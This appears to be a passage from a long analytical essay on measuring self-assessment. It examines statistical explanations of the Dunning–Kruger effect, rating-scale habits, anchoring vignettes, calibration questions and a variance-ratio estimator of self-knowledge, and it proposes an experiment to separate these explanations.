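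The answer fails if people also overrate themselves in general. Without the two added points, the bottom quarter of Group B would overrate themselves by 1.7 points and the top quarter would underrate themselves by 1.7. With two points added to everyone's rating, the bottom quarter overrate themselves by 3.7 points and the top quarter overrate themselves by 0.3. The lopsidedness comes entirely from a uniform shift. The psychologists Krueger and Mueller made this objection in 2002, and critics have repeated versions of it since.

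Random numbers can also produce the basic pattern. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023) describes a simulation in which researchers gave 1,154 fictional people random test scores and random self-ratings from 1 to 100. When the people were grouped into quarters by test score, each quarter's average self-rating was about 50. Since people in the bottom quarter outperform only 12.5% of the group on average, they overestimated themselves by nearly 40 points.

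The fictional people in this simulation had no self-knowledge, so it shows only that the pattern can appear even if low scorers are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. People sometimes cite such simulations as evidence that the effect isn't real and that we know ourselves better than Dunning and Kruger thought, but they don't support either conclusion.

### When the test is wrong and the person is right

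So far I have assumed that researchers can measure true levels, but they usually have one test score, which also depends on luck, tiredness and which questions came up.

Suppose people know their true levels exactly and report them without compression. If the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 1, the bottom quarter by test score will average 2.2 on the test and rate themselves 2.7. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the same as the true levels, they will average 1.4 and rate themselves 3.2. They then seem to overrate themselves by 1.8 points, although every rating is right. This happens because people who were unlucky on the test are more likely to land in the bottom quarter, and bad luck lowers their scores but not their self-ratings.

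A noisy test can also hide the difference between Groups A and B. If only a third of the variation in test scores came from true levels, Group A's correlation would fall from 1 to 0.58, the same as Group B's with a perfect test.

The lowest and highest possible scores on a test cause a similar problem. Suppose everyone's estimate of their score out of ten is equally likely to be two points too low, right or two points too high. People who scored 5 will estimate 5 on average. People who scored 0 can't go below 0, so their estimates are 0, 0 and 2, an average of 0.7. People who scored 10 can't go above 10, so their estimates average 9.3. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) uses limits like these to explain the effect. In the card puzzle study, everyone in the top quarter had a perfect score, so none of them could have overestimated it.

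Greenberg and Cobeta's *Study Report* (2024) provides data for estimating how much of a real result noise can explain. They gave 1,817 Americans a range of intelligence tasks and asked each how many out of 100 random people of the same age and gender they would beat on an accurate IQ test. The bottom quarter said 63 on average, and the top quarter said 70.

Greenberg and Cobeta estimate that their test scores correlated at 0.75 with general intelligence. The bottom and top quarters' scores put them at the 12th and 88th percentiles. If test scores and general intelligence both follow bell curves, people in those quarters who knew their general intelligence perfectly would have placed themselves, on average, at about the 22nd and 78th percentiles. Noise in the test therefore shrinks the expected gap between the quarters' self-placements from 75 percentile points to about 55, compared with an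 actual gap of 7.

Most of the flattening in this study came from how people rated themselves, not from the test. Greenberg and Cobeta tried to reproduce the flattening by simulating people who place themselves somewhere between the average and their true ability. The simulated line had the right slope but was too low. When they added six IQ points to everyone's self-assessment, it matched the real line almost exactly.

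This is the same case as Group B, with different numbers. Greenberg and Cobeta doubt that so much shrinkage is rational, because adults have had years of evidence about their own intelligence. They suspect that people underreact to that evidence.

That may be right, but Group A would have produced the same line. Some people may know that they are near the bottom and still be unwilling to write a number below 45. "How many out of 100 would you beat?" leaves less room for personal interpretation than a rating out of ten, so I expect more of Group B than of Group A in these answers, though the averages for each quarter can't confirm this.

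### Are low scorers worse at judging themselves?

The dual burden makes a more specific prediction than the Dunning–Kruger pattern. If low scorers have particular trouble recognising their mistakes, their self-estimates should follow their scores less closely than other people's do, so the line relating estimates to scores should be flatter at the bottom than at the top. In Groups A and B, the line is equally flat throughout.

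In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths looked for this bend. In their model, people start with an expectation of how good they are, judge whether they got each question right, and revise the expectation accordingly. They misjudge each answer with probability ε (epsilon). If ε is 0, they always know whether they were right, and if it is 0.5, their judgments are no better than a coin toss.

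One version of the model gives everyone the same ε. The other lets it fall as people do better:

*ε = ε₀ − α × share of questions answered correctly*

The two versions predict almost the same averages for each quarter, so researchers need enough people at every score to tell them apart. Jansen and colleagues repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic studies online, with 3,515 people in one and 3,543 in the other. Each test had 20 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the best-fitting values of ε.

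| Test | Same for everyone | Varying: at a score of 0 | Varying: at a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Logic | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The second version fitted better on both tests, and the samples were large enough that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This result supports Kruger and Dunning's view that poor performers are less able to tell whether they are right.

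The difference is also small. Letting ε vary reduced the model's squared error by about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. The values of ε suggest that even the best performers weren't much good at judging their answers, but these values aren't direct measurements. Jansen and colleagues fixed how sure people in the model were of themselves beforehand, and say that changing this would have much the same effect as changing ε. The values can still support the broader claim that low scorers' estimates respond less to how they did.

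Guessing may account for some of this. Each question had five options, so someone who knows nothing will get about 4 out of 20. The difference between people who score 2 and people who score 6 is then largely luck, and their self-ratings can't reflect luck they don't know they had. The model allows for guessing by treating it as part of the chance of being right, but I'm not sure that is enough for the lowest scorers.

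In *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, Gignac (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from two samples of the same size, tested in the same subjects. Gignac compared a straight line with a flexible curve and measured how much more low scorers overestimated themselves than the straight line predicted. The excess was at most 7 to 9 percentile points and applied to about 0.2% of participants, or roughly seven people in each sample, all of whom had scored no better than chance. The tests were also much less reliable at the extremes.

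These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Jansen and colleagues test whether the line relating self-ratings to performance bends, and find that it does. Gignac estimates how many people the bend meaningfully affects, and finds that it is only about 0.2%. Neither result means that the other 99.8% judge their own ability well, because Gignac's analysis counts a straight but nearly flat line as no effect.

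*Skill and self-knowledge* tests the dual burden more directly. Participants solved puzzles that involved completing a visual pattern. The researchers measured skill on one set of puzzles and overestimation on another, so that a run of bad luck couldn't both put someone among the low scorers and make their estimate look too high. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.42 for estimates of score and −0.53 for estimates of rank.

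If everyone gives a similar estimate, a lower score automatically means a larger overestimate. This is why low scorers overestimated themselves more. Differences in how well people could judge their own answers contributed almost nothing to the pattern, and if anything slightly reduced it.

The card puzzles and the visual puzzles may differ because people can fail at them in different ways. People who use a wrong rule for the cards think they know the answer, while people who can't find the pattern in a grid of shapes may know they are stuck. If so, the dual burden exists for some tasks, and how much it matters depends on how often people's mistakes feel right to them.

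Looks are a useful comparison, because being plain shouldn't make anyone a worse judge of faces. Greenberg and Cobeta describe research from *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* in which people's ratings of their own looks rose much more slowly than other people's ratings of them. The Dunning–Kruger pattern therefore appears even where the dual burden has no obvious way to cause it.

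The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes how Chris Dawson and David de Meza reanalysed large replication datasets, allowing for randomness in both test scores and predictions. They found that the most able people were the most overconfident, the reverse of the usual pattern. For this to be true, self-estimates would have to rise by more than a point for each extra point of true skill, and noise in the tests would have to be hiding it. I doubt this holds generally, because noise explained only 20 of the 68 percentile points by which the gap between top and bottom had shrunk in Greenberg and Cobeta's data.

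Dunning replies to the statistical critics that people still misjudge themselves, whatever the reason, so the effect is real and only its cause is in dispute. In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) separate the common finding that poor performers overestimate themselves more from Dunning's dual-burden explanation of it. This distinction seems right to me, but for self-ratings out of ten even the finding is uncertain. Nobody in Group A misjudges anything, and a noisy test can make accurate people look wrong.

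### Is 20 out of 25 an IQ of 135 or 112?

To compare self-ratings with test scores, researchers have to put both on the same scale, and the conversion can change who seems to overrate themselves.

Gignac and Zajenkowski asked 929 people to compare their intelligence with other people's by marking one of 25 boxes, and then gave them an intelligence test. To compare the ratings with the test scores, they converted the boxes to IQ points. The middle box, number 13, counted as 100, and each step up or down from it added or subtracted five points.

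Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects that this gives people opinions they probably don't hold. Box 20 becomes an IQ of 135, which only about one person in a hundred exceeds. Someone who marks it more likely means that they are smarter than about four in five people, and that is an IQ of about 112. Hiller suggests treating the boxes as percentiles and converting those to IQ:

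| Box marked | IQ in steps of five | IQ if boxes are percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 86 |
| 10 | 85 | 95 |
| 15 | 110 | 103 |
| 20 | 135 | 112 |
| 23 | 150 | 119 |

Suppose someone with a measured IQ of 120 marks box 20. They have overrated themselves by 15 points under the first conversion and underrated themselves by 8 under the second. Someone with an IQ of 85 who marks box 10 is exactly right under the first conversion and 10 points too high under the second. The same two answers therefore produce a Dunning–Kruger pattern under the second conversion but not under the first, where the person with the higher IQ overrates themselves and the other is accurate.

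Hiller acknowledges this argument's weak point, which is that nobody asked the participants what they meant by the boxes. The percentile reading is a guess, though I think it is a better one than the reading in which people claim an IQ of 150.

Gignac and Zajenkowski relied on two tests they had proposed, rather than on the average errors. One checks whether the line relating self-ratings to scores bends. The other, called the Glejser test, checks whether self-ratings scatter more widely around the line at one end than at the other, as they might if low scorers were guessing. They found a straight line and even scatter. Hiller argued that the conversion could have caused this too, since stretching the ends of a scale can straighten a bent line. In their reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), they repeated the analysis with Hiller's conversion and again found no evidence for the effect,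 so the choice of conversion didn't decide this result, even though it changes individual people's errors.

Compression might determine the results of some studies. Suppose four people at levels 2, 4, 6 and 8 know their levels exactly but rate themselves 6, 6, 7 and 9, because they are reluctant to go below 6 but happy to distinguish a 7 from a 9. If their ratings are plotted against their levels, the line is flat at the bottom and steep at the top, which is the bend that the dual-burden account predicts. Hiller raises the same doubt about a study of financial knowledge in which people rated themselves from 1 to 7, because nobody has shown that the steps on such a scale are equal.

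The two tests can also miss poor self-knowledge altogether, because they check only whether low scorers are worse at judging themselves than everyone else. Group B would pass both, with a straight line and even scatter, although its members have little idea how good they are.

These tests do not always give the same result. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024, *Does the Dunning-Kruger effect exist*) applied them to estimates that people gave after each set of intelligence tasks, and both tests favoured the effect. Estimates hardly rose with scores among low scorers but rose clearly among high scorers. The researchers interpret this cautiously. Their participants estimated percentiles, which makes Hiller's objection less of a worry, but noise and the limits of the tests could still have produced this pattern.

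The wording of the question also affects the results. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* reports that students who rated their general knowledge of politics mostly recognised that they didn't know much. The researchers, Hall and Smith, think earlier studies found more overconfidence because participants judged how they had done on a particular test.

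### False differences between groups

Researchers often want to know whether one group knows itself better than another. If the groups use the scale differently, comparing their self-ratings with their test scores can show a difference in self-knowledge that does not exist.

Group C has the same true levels as Group A, and its members also know their levels exactly. Both groups centre their ratings on 7, but for each extra point of true level, ratings rise by two thirds of a point in Group C and one third in Group A.

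| | Group A | Group C |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, bottom quarter | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Overestimate, bottom quarter | +3.7 | +2.8 |
| Average rating, top quarter | 7.8 | 8.7 |

The two groups differ only in how far apart they space their answers. A researcher would probably still report that the low scorers in Group C have more insight into their weaknesses. If the groups came from different countries, someone would attribute the difference to national character.

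Combining people who use the scale differently can also lower the correlation, as it did for Ward and colleagues' four students. If half the people at each level in Group A rated themselves one point lower than the other half, the correlation for the whole group would fall from 1 to 0.8.

*Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) shows how this can work with real people, using British data on 4,429 people born in a single week in 1970. The study combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into one measure of ability. Its measure of self-rating combined seven questions about how good the children thought they were at school subjects and whether they thought they were clever. At the same level of ability, girls rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than boys. But ratings rose with ability in the same way for both, and the line plotting ratings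 against ability bent by about the same amount.

Adamecz and colleagues' published equations give the gap between self-rating and ability for a boy and a girl at two levels, in standard deviations:

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Ability one standard deviation below average | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Ability one standard deviation above average | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Girls seem to judge themselves more accurately than boys among weaker children, and less accurately among stronger ones. A study of only a remedial class and a study of only a selective school would therefore each find a clear result, but the results would contradict each other. Yet a one-point rise in ability goes with the same rise in self-rating for girls and boys. A constant gap of 0.3 between girls' and boys' self-ratings explains both differences, and Adamecz and colleagues rightly conclude that the level of self-assessment differs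 by gender while the Dunning–Kruger pattern doesn't.

They also describe men as overconfident and women as underconfident, which the data can't support. The researchers set the average of both measures to zero, so by definition the children as a group neither overrate nor underrate themselves. The study shows that girls rated themselves lower than equally able boys, but it can't show whether the girls or the boys were more accurate.

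It also can't show whether the girls thought less of themselves. One question asked whether "I am clever" applied very much, somewhat or not at all. A boy and a girl could hold the same opinion of themselves and still choose different answers, if she thinks "very much" is for the cleverest child in the school and he thinks it is for anyone who usually passes. Lower confidence is at least as plausible and would produce the same answers. It would also matter more, because a girl who believes she is less able might drop a subject she could have done well in.

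The same doubt applies to the bend in the line. Ability explained 27.6% of the variation in self-ratings when Adamecz and colleagues allowed for the bend, and 25.0% when they didn't. They take this as support for the Dunning–Kruger effect, and they still found the bend after leaving out the children with the highest and lowest test scores. But several questions, such as whether the child was good at mathematics, offered only "yes", "no" and "I don't know". A child who is weak at mathematics and one who is hopeless at it will both say no, so their self-ratings can't differ on that question even if both children know exactly how good they are.

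## How can scale use be separated from self-knowledge?

Two children who both say they aren't good at mathematics might still predict very different marks on a test. To separate scale use from self-knowledge, researchers need a further answer, such as a predicted mark, alongside the self-rating.

### Asking for a score instead of a rating

The simplest method is to ask people how many questions they got right on a particular test, or expect to get right. As with paid predictions, this fixes the meaning of each number, so people who know their level but squeeze their ratings into a narrow range should answer accurately. People who are unsure of their level will still answer close to the average.

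The method depends on people actually estimating a count. Someone who thinks of themselves as "about a seven" may write 7 for a ten-question test without picturing the sums, and their scale use then carries over into the prediction. An awkward total, such as 23 questions, makes this shortcut harder. Luck also affects scores on short tests. A person who can solve half of all sums will score anywhere from 3 to 7 on most ten-question tests, so it is better to compare predictions with the score on a much longer test.

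Asking people what percentage of others they would beat also fixes the meaning of the number, but to answer accurately they need to know how others did. Suppose a student correctly thinks she solved 12 of 20 problems, and the average was 14. If she believes the average was 10, she will place herself in the upper half when she belongs in the lower half, even though she knows her own score.

A researcher who asks people both to rate themselves and to predict their score can see how differently people with the same prediction rate themselves. Leaving a week between the two questions makes people less likely to just repeat a number. They can still exaggerate either answer to look good.

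### Rating other people on the same scale

Another method is to have people first rate an invented person, described in a short "anchoring vignette", on the same scale they use for themselves. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, give the example of Tom, whose swollen legs make it an effort to walk around his home. Suppose an employed and an unemployed person both report "moderate" problems with moving around, but the employed person rates Tom's problems as mild and the unemployed person rates them as severe. The employed person then feels worse off than Tom and the unemployed person feels better off, although they gave themselves the same rating.

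Coenen, Golsteyn and colleagues (2021), in *Personality traits and academic performance*, used a simple version with first-year students at a Dutch university. The students rated from 1 to 7 how well "always prepared" described themselves, a hairdresser and a surgeon. The researchers then replaced each self-rating with its position relative to the other two:

| Self-rating | New score |
|---|---|
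| Below the hairdresser | 1 |
| Same as the hairdresser | 2 |
| Between the two | 3 |
| Same as the surgeon | 4 |
| Above the surgeon | 5 |

A student who rates herself 5, the hairdresser 3 and the surgeon 6 gets a new score of 3. Another student who also rates himself 5, but rates the hairdresser 5 and the surgeon 7, gets a new score of 2. Each extra vignette adds two possible scores. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* uses three vignettes, which convert answers on a five-point scale into scores from 1 to 7.

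The recoding depends on people rating the vignettes in the expected order. About 80% of the students rated surgeons as better prepared than hairdressers. For "gets stressed out easily", only 57% rated surgeons as calmer, while 22% rated the two the same and 22% rated hairdressers as calmer. Some students may have been thinking of how stressful an operating theatre is.

After the correction, conscientiousness was less closely related to course grades, and the negative relationship between risk-taking and grades disappeared. Coenen and colleagues conclude that differences in scale use had inflated both relationships. However, the new score combines the errors in three answers and has fewer steps than the original, which would also weaken its relationship with grades. "A surgeon" is a poor vignette because students have to imagine everything else about the person.

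For a skill, vignettes that state how well the person performs would be more useful. Suppose a student gives a 6 to Sam, who solves two in ten sums, and an 8 to Lee, who solves eight. If the student gives themselves a 7, halfway between the two, they presumably believe that they solve about five in ten. Because Sam's and Lee's levels are known, this correction works even if everyone squeezes their ratings in the same way. The surgeon and hairdresser vignettes can only show how one student's ratings differ from another's.

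### Do people judge themselves as they judge Tom?

Vignettes work only if people all picture the same condition when they read about Tom and rate him by the same standard they use for themselves. Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions on older people in England, using self-ratings of memory and concentration from 1,782 people and self-ratings of mobility from 1,280.

To find the standards that people apply to themselves, the researchers compared self-ratings with test scores, walking speed and reported difficulty with specific tasks such as bathing. They then checked whether people applied the same standards to the vignettes. Their main test rejected the hypothesis that they did for both memory and mobility. A weaker test, which needs fewer assumptions, rejected it only for mobility.

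People under 65 who weren't working reported more trouble with memory and concentration than their test scores implied, but they didn't rate the people in the vignettes more harshly. They may have wanted to justify not working, or the tests may have missed something. If they did want to justify themselves, vignettes can't correct for it, because that motive doesn't affect how they rate other people. The same goes for modesty and boasting. Someone who gives a 10 to a person described as solving every sum, but would never give themselves a 10, will appear to think less of their own ability than they do.

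The assumption that everyone pictures the same condition also failed, even though more than 93% of people never rated a vignette as healthier than one meant to describe a milder problem. Two people can agree that Tom is worse off than someone else and still imagine his condition differently. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, which covered eight countries in Africa and Asia, found that both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries. People from the same country pictured the vignettes similarly enough in some countries, mostly in Africa, but not in others.

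Researchers could test for modesty directly by borrowing the design of *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. Its participants described and rated their health, and in a later interview rated vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. Similarly, people could rate their own arithmetic and, some weeks later, rate a supposed stranger whose test results are actually theirs. If they give the stranger an 8 and themselves a 7, they are either applying a stricter standard to themselves or don't know how well they did. Telling them their results before they rate themselves would rule out the second possibility.

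### Circles that are equally dark for everyone

Calibration questions avoid the problem of imagining another person. In the slider study by Benjamin and colleagues, everybody rated the same 18 things, which were the darkness of three circles, the curviness of three lines, the size of three regions on an invented continent, and nine vignettes.

The researchers compare each person's answers with the sample's average answers. Suppose the average ratings for three circles are 30, 50 and 70 out of 100, and one person rates them 50, 60 and 70. Each of this person's ratings equals 35 + 0.5 × the average. If they then rate their happiness at 65, that corresponds to (65 − 35) / 0.5, or 60, on the average person's scale.

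In practice, the researchers correct group statistics, such as averages and correlations, rather than individuals' ratings, because individual slopes are imprecise. Even with 18 questions, the slopes had an average standard error of 0.27, compared with a standard deviation of 0.38 between people. Dividing by a slope estimated near zero also gives absurd results.

Researchers who use calibration questions assume that different people's answers are linearly related, that everyone sees the same thing despite using different screens, and that people rate circles much as they rate their lives. The last assumption is the most doubtful. People who rated the circles, lines and regions higher also tended to rate their own well-being higher, but the correlation was only 0.12. It was 0.39 for the vignettes, though people may have imagined their own lives while reading them. Using a larger set of questions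 on 60 topics, the researchers estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use carry over from topic to topic.

The correction brought people's ratings of their own height and weight closer to the facts. On a measure where 1 would be a perfect match, the figure rose from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. But the procedure removes random error along with differences in scale use, and about four fifths of the variance it removed from well-being ratings was random error. The improvement for height and weight may therefore come more from removing random error than from correcting scale use.

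Calibration questions translate each person's answers into those of the average respondent, which can remove false differences between people or groups. But if everyone squeezes their ratings into the range from six to nine by the same amount, the correction changes nothing, so it can't show that a typical person's 7 stands for a belief of 5.

### Finding habits in the answers themselves

Some methods need no vignettes or circles. The crudest is to rescale each person's answers so that everyone has the same average and spread. This treats every difference in spread as a difference in how people use the scale. Someone who answers 6, 7 and 8 for three skills will look the same as someone who answers 1, 5 and 9, even if the first person really is about equally good at all three. Benjamin and colleagues reject the method for this reason.

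Statistical models of response style allow a more careful correction. Kutscher and Eid's overview divides them into models that infer patterns of scale use from the data and models in which the researcher specifies the patterns beforehand. The mixture model that sorted people into ordinary, extreme and narrow users is of the first type. It can also estimate each person's trait while accounting for their group's pattern, but it needs large samples. A tree model, which is of the second type, treats an answer as the result of several decisions, such as whether to take a side, which side to take, and whether to choose the end of the scale. The correction works only if the researcher has specified the right decisions.

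The response styles in a sample are hard to predict. Among American online workers rating their job satisfaction, the mixture model identified a group that avoided the ends of the scale, but among Australian employees it instead identified one that favoured the two highest and two lowest numbers. Kutscher and Eid also cite work in which different models removed different amounts of response style from the same data.

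These models also can't distinguish a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale from real uncertainty. Someone who is unsure of every answer will give ratings closer to the middle, and the model will treat this as response style. Correcting for it would then make the person seem more confident than they are.

Forced-choice questions ask people which of two statements describes them better, for example "I am patient" or "I am well organised". This leaves no scale on which people could cluster their answers, and neither answer is more flattering because earlier raters found the statements equally desirable. The matching can fail, however, since an applicant for an accounting job may think it better to seem organised than patient. People also find these questions slower and harder to answer, and according to the studies that Kutscher and Eid review, the data are not always better than those from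 rating scales.

The choices mainly show how a person's qualities rank against one another. Two people who are slightly better at arithmetic than at spelling will choose the same statement, even if one is excellent at both subjects and the other is terrible at both. A researcher who wants to compare self-assessments with test scores across people needs a further model to estimate each person's level.

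### Dividing one variance by another

Falk and colleagues estimate self-knowledge from the pattern of a person's repeated answers, without comparing them to an external measure. In their shrinkage model, a person's impression of their own level has a weight of τ / (1 + τ), where τ is the precision of their self-knowledge.

Suppose one person rates themselves on many traits, several times each. Their true levels on these traits have a variance of σ². By the definition of τ, their impressions of any one trait scatter around its true level with a variance of σ² / τ. Both kinds of variation reach the answers after multiplication by the same weight, so

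*variance between traits = weight² × σ²*

*variance within a trait = weight² × σ² / τ*

Dividing the variance between traits by the variance within a trait cancels the weight and σ², leaving τ. If σ² is 4 and τ is 0.5, the weight is one third, the variance between traits is 0.44 and the variance within a trait is 0.89, which gives a ratio of 0.5.

If the same person used only half as much of the scale, every deviation would halve. Both variances would then fall to a quarter of what they were, and their ratio would stay the same.

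| | Between traits | Within a trait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| τ = 0.5, half the range | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| τ = 2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 2.0 |

The people in the top and bottom rows rate themselves equally consistently from one occasion to the next, though one knows themselves much better than the other. The person in the middle row is more consistent than either, but only because they use a narrower range of the scale. A researcher who looked only at consistency would therefore be misled about all three. The ratio also stays the same if people misjudge how well they know themselves, because a wrong weight changes both variances by the same factor.

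When people answer each question only a few times, their average answer for each trait is still noisy, which makes the traits look more different than they are. With *T* answers per question, the ratio is too high by 1 / *T*, so Falk and colleagues subtract that amount and make a small adjustment to the variance within traits. In their simulations, asking 15 questions three times placed 80% of people in the correct half of the population for self-knowledge. Asking 50 questions three times raised this to 88%, while asking the 15 questions ten times raised it to only 83%. Estimates for individuals are rough, since the paper's formula gives a standard error of about 5.5 for someone with a τ of 12 who answers 15 questions four times.

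### When the ratio is wrong

The wish to look good cancels out only if it affects every question the same way. Suppose the person with a τ of 0.5 moves each answer a fifth of the way towards the most approved one, which is 10 for half the questions and 4 for the other half. The variance within traits falls to 0.57, but the variance between traits rises to 0.64, because the approved answers are far apart. The ratio of between-trait to within-trait variance becomes 1.1, and the person seems to know themselves more than twice as well as they do.

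Falk and colleagues describe a version of the estimator for questions with different averages. It first subtracts the whole group's average answer to each question, which should remove any bias that everyone shares. The estimate would still be too high for people who care more than others about approval.

Rounding most affects people who use a narrow part of the scale. Rounding answers to whole numbers adds about 0.08 to the variance within each trait. This lowers the ratio from 0.50 to 0.46 for the person who uses the whole range, and to 0.36 for the one who uses half of it. Accidental marking errors have the same effect. On an ordinary scale, then, the ratio doesn't completely cancel out scale use, and a person who uses a narrow range will seem to know themselves slightly less well.

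The top of the scale can have the opposite effect. Someone whose answers about punctuality would be 9, 10, 11 and 12 if the scale went higher has to answer 9, 10, 10 and 10, which cuts the variance from 1.67 to 0.25. If their other traits are further from the top, they will look surer of themselves than they are. People who choose one end or the other on every question can get a very high estimate for the same reason.

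Memory is a further problem, because the model assumes that people judge themselves afresh each time. If they remember answering 7 and repeat it, the variance within traits shrinks, and halving it doubles the estimate. Falk and colleagues reworded the questions and left a week between sessions to reduce this. They also point out that people in the dot experiment didn't improve when the images were repeated, with an average error of 1.34 categories the first time and 1.35 the fourth. But people can remember calling themselves patient much more easily than they can remember a cloud of dots.

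Consistent errors also raise the estimate. In the dot experiment, the estimator ranked people well, and those with higher estimates gave answers that followed the true counts more closely. The median estimate was 3.55 after the long display and 1.45 after the short one. But the share of variation that the true counts explained after the long display implies a τ of only about 0.54. Much of the gap between 3.55 and 0.54 is probably due to people who saw too many dots in every image, or too few.

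### Does the ratio find people who know themselves?

Despite these weaknesses, the estimator did well in the German survey that gave a median τ of about 12. The survey's 740 participants answered 15 personality statements four times, rated their altruism from 0 to 10, and decided how much of €1 to give to a charity for children with cancer.

The altruism ratings explained 36% of the variation in donations among people with above-median estimates of self-knowledge, and 13% among the rest. The paper's introduction calls the 13% a baseline, but the figure for the whole sample was 23%. Self-ratings of willingness to take risks explained very little of the variation in lottery choices in either group, although the relative difference was large, with 2.6% among people with high estimates and 0.1% among the rest.

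The method might simply select people who spread their answers out, since a wider range of altruism ratings can predict more. The researchers checked this by splitting the sample in other ways. Choosing people whose answers varied most between traits strengthened the relationship between ratings and choices by 66% for risk and 3% for altruism. Choosing those whose answers were steadiest strengthened it by 27% and 8%. Choosing people by the ratio strengthened it more than either, by 85% and 17%.

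Falk and colleagues also showed participants two pairs of circles and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much darker or larger one circle was than the other. People who gave high numbers for darkness tended to give high numbers for size, and rated themselves as more altruistic and more willing to take risks. But their circle ratings were unrelated to their estimated τ, as expected if the ratio removes scale use.

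Adjusting self-ratings with anchoring vignettes made them worse at predicting behaviour on average. Using one common attention check also weakened the relationship between self-ratings and behaviour for eight of the ten behaviours studied. Selecting people with a high estimated τ strengthened it for all ten.

A wish to be consistent could still explain part of the result. People with that wish would give steady answers about their personality and, having just called themselves altruistic, might donate more to match. The researchers found similar improvements for smoking, owning risky investments and performance-related pay in a German panel survey with more than 21,000 respondents. Few people would buy shares to match their survey answers, so this explanation is less likely there.

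### An experiment to separate the explanations

The variance ratio can't show why a person whose level is 5 rates themselves 7. To find out, researchers need to measure the person's level and change one possible cause at a time.

Suppose they recruit 1,600 adults with a wide range of ability and have them solve 60 sums without learning their scores. Going by ordinary luck alone, the scores should correlate at about 0.96 with true levels. The researchers then randomly vary three things, which makes eight groups of 200:

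- **Question:** half rate their mental arithmetic from 0 to 10, and half predict how many of ten similar sums they would solve.
- **Audience:** half answer alone, and half read their answer aloud to strangers who won't learn their score.
- **Payment:** half get a flat fee, and half earn more for accurate or honest answers.

Paying people for accuracy would turn a plain rating into a prediction. Researchers could instead reward honest ratings using Prelec's scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, if people trust it.

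Afterwards, a randomly chosen half of each group solves 20 practice sums and sees their results. Everyone then answers their question again. Finally, everyone rates some known quantities, such as their own height and the darkness of a few circles.

Suppose each explanation operates alone, and true levels average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. In the habit case, people know their level but report 7 + (level − 5) / 3. In the uncertainty case, τ is 0.5 and people start out expecting to be an 8. In the image case, people know their level and use the numbers literally, but move their rating two thirds of the way from that level towards 8 because they think 8 sounds best. In all three cases, the average rating is 7 and ratings rise by a third of a point for each extra point of true level.

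Each cell gives the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation with the true level. The known quantity has the same distribution as the true levels, and no rating of it is more flattering than another.

| | Habit | Uncertainty | Image motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rating, alone, unpaid | 7.0, 0.7, 1.00 | 7.0, 1.2, 0.58 | 7.0, 0.7, 1.00 |
| Predicted score instead | 5.0, 2.0, 1.00 | 7.0, 1.2, 0.58 | 7.0, 0.7, 1.00 |
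| Plain rating, read aloud | 7.0, 0.7, 1.00 | 7.0, 1.2, 0.58 | 7.4, 0.4, 1.00 |
| Plain rating, paid enough to be honest | 7.0, 0.7, 1.00 | 7.0, 1.2, 0.58 | 5.0, 2.0, 1.00 |
| Plain rating after feedback | 7.0, 0.7, 1.00 | 5.6, 1.8, 0.90 | 7.0, 0.7, 1.00 |
| Known quantity | 7.0, 0.7, 1.00 | 5.0, 2.0, 1.00 | 5.0, 2.0, 1.00 |

The figures for reading aloud are based on the assumption that an audience moves people's ratings four fifths of the way towards 8, rather than two thirds of the way. If the audience preferred modesty, the mean would fall instead. The feedback figures are based on the assumption that people combine their practice results sensibly with what they already thought, which raises τ from 0.5 to about 4.3.

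Habit and image motives look identical in an ordinary survey, and only changing the question, the audience or the payment can tell them apart. Uncertainty lowers the correlation from the start, and only feedback raises it. Real people will be a mixture, so researchers would measure how far each change moves the results. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, comparing two groups of 800 people gives a margin of error of about 0.15 points. The margin is about twice as large when testing whether payment matters more in front of an audience.

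### What researchers have already tried

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Oswald's students rated their height, a known quantity, and the women averaged 4.9. So if people have a general habit of centring their answers on 7, it doesn't apply to everything. Clark and Friesen asked paid and unpaid students for the same predictions and found no noticeable difference. This counts against a strong image motive when the numbers have a fixed meaning and nobody is watching.

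Ewers and Zimmermann varied the audience, but participants could only answer "better" or "worse", and all could earn money for being right. Alamaa came closest to a crossed design, varying both whether an observer could check people's guesses and whether people would learn their own rank. Everyone guessed ranks for money, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered a plain rating question. Kruger and Dunning's training on card puzzles made low scorers' estimates far more accurate, but it taught them the skill rather than telling them their score.

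None of these experiments had some people give a plain rating and others a prediction while also varying the audience and the payment. They therefore don't compare a rating out of ten with a predicted score out of ten for the same skill, which is the comparison that matters most for the cluster from six to nine.

Even the full experiment could not separate some explanations. Payment might make people think harder as well as answer more honestly. The correlation would help distinguish these effects, since thinking harder should raise it, while dropping a uniform exaggeration should not. But if some people exaggerate more than others, honesty would raise the correlation too.

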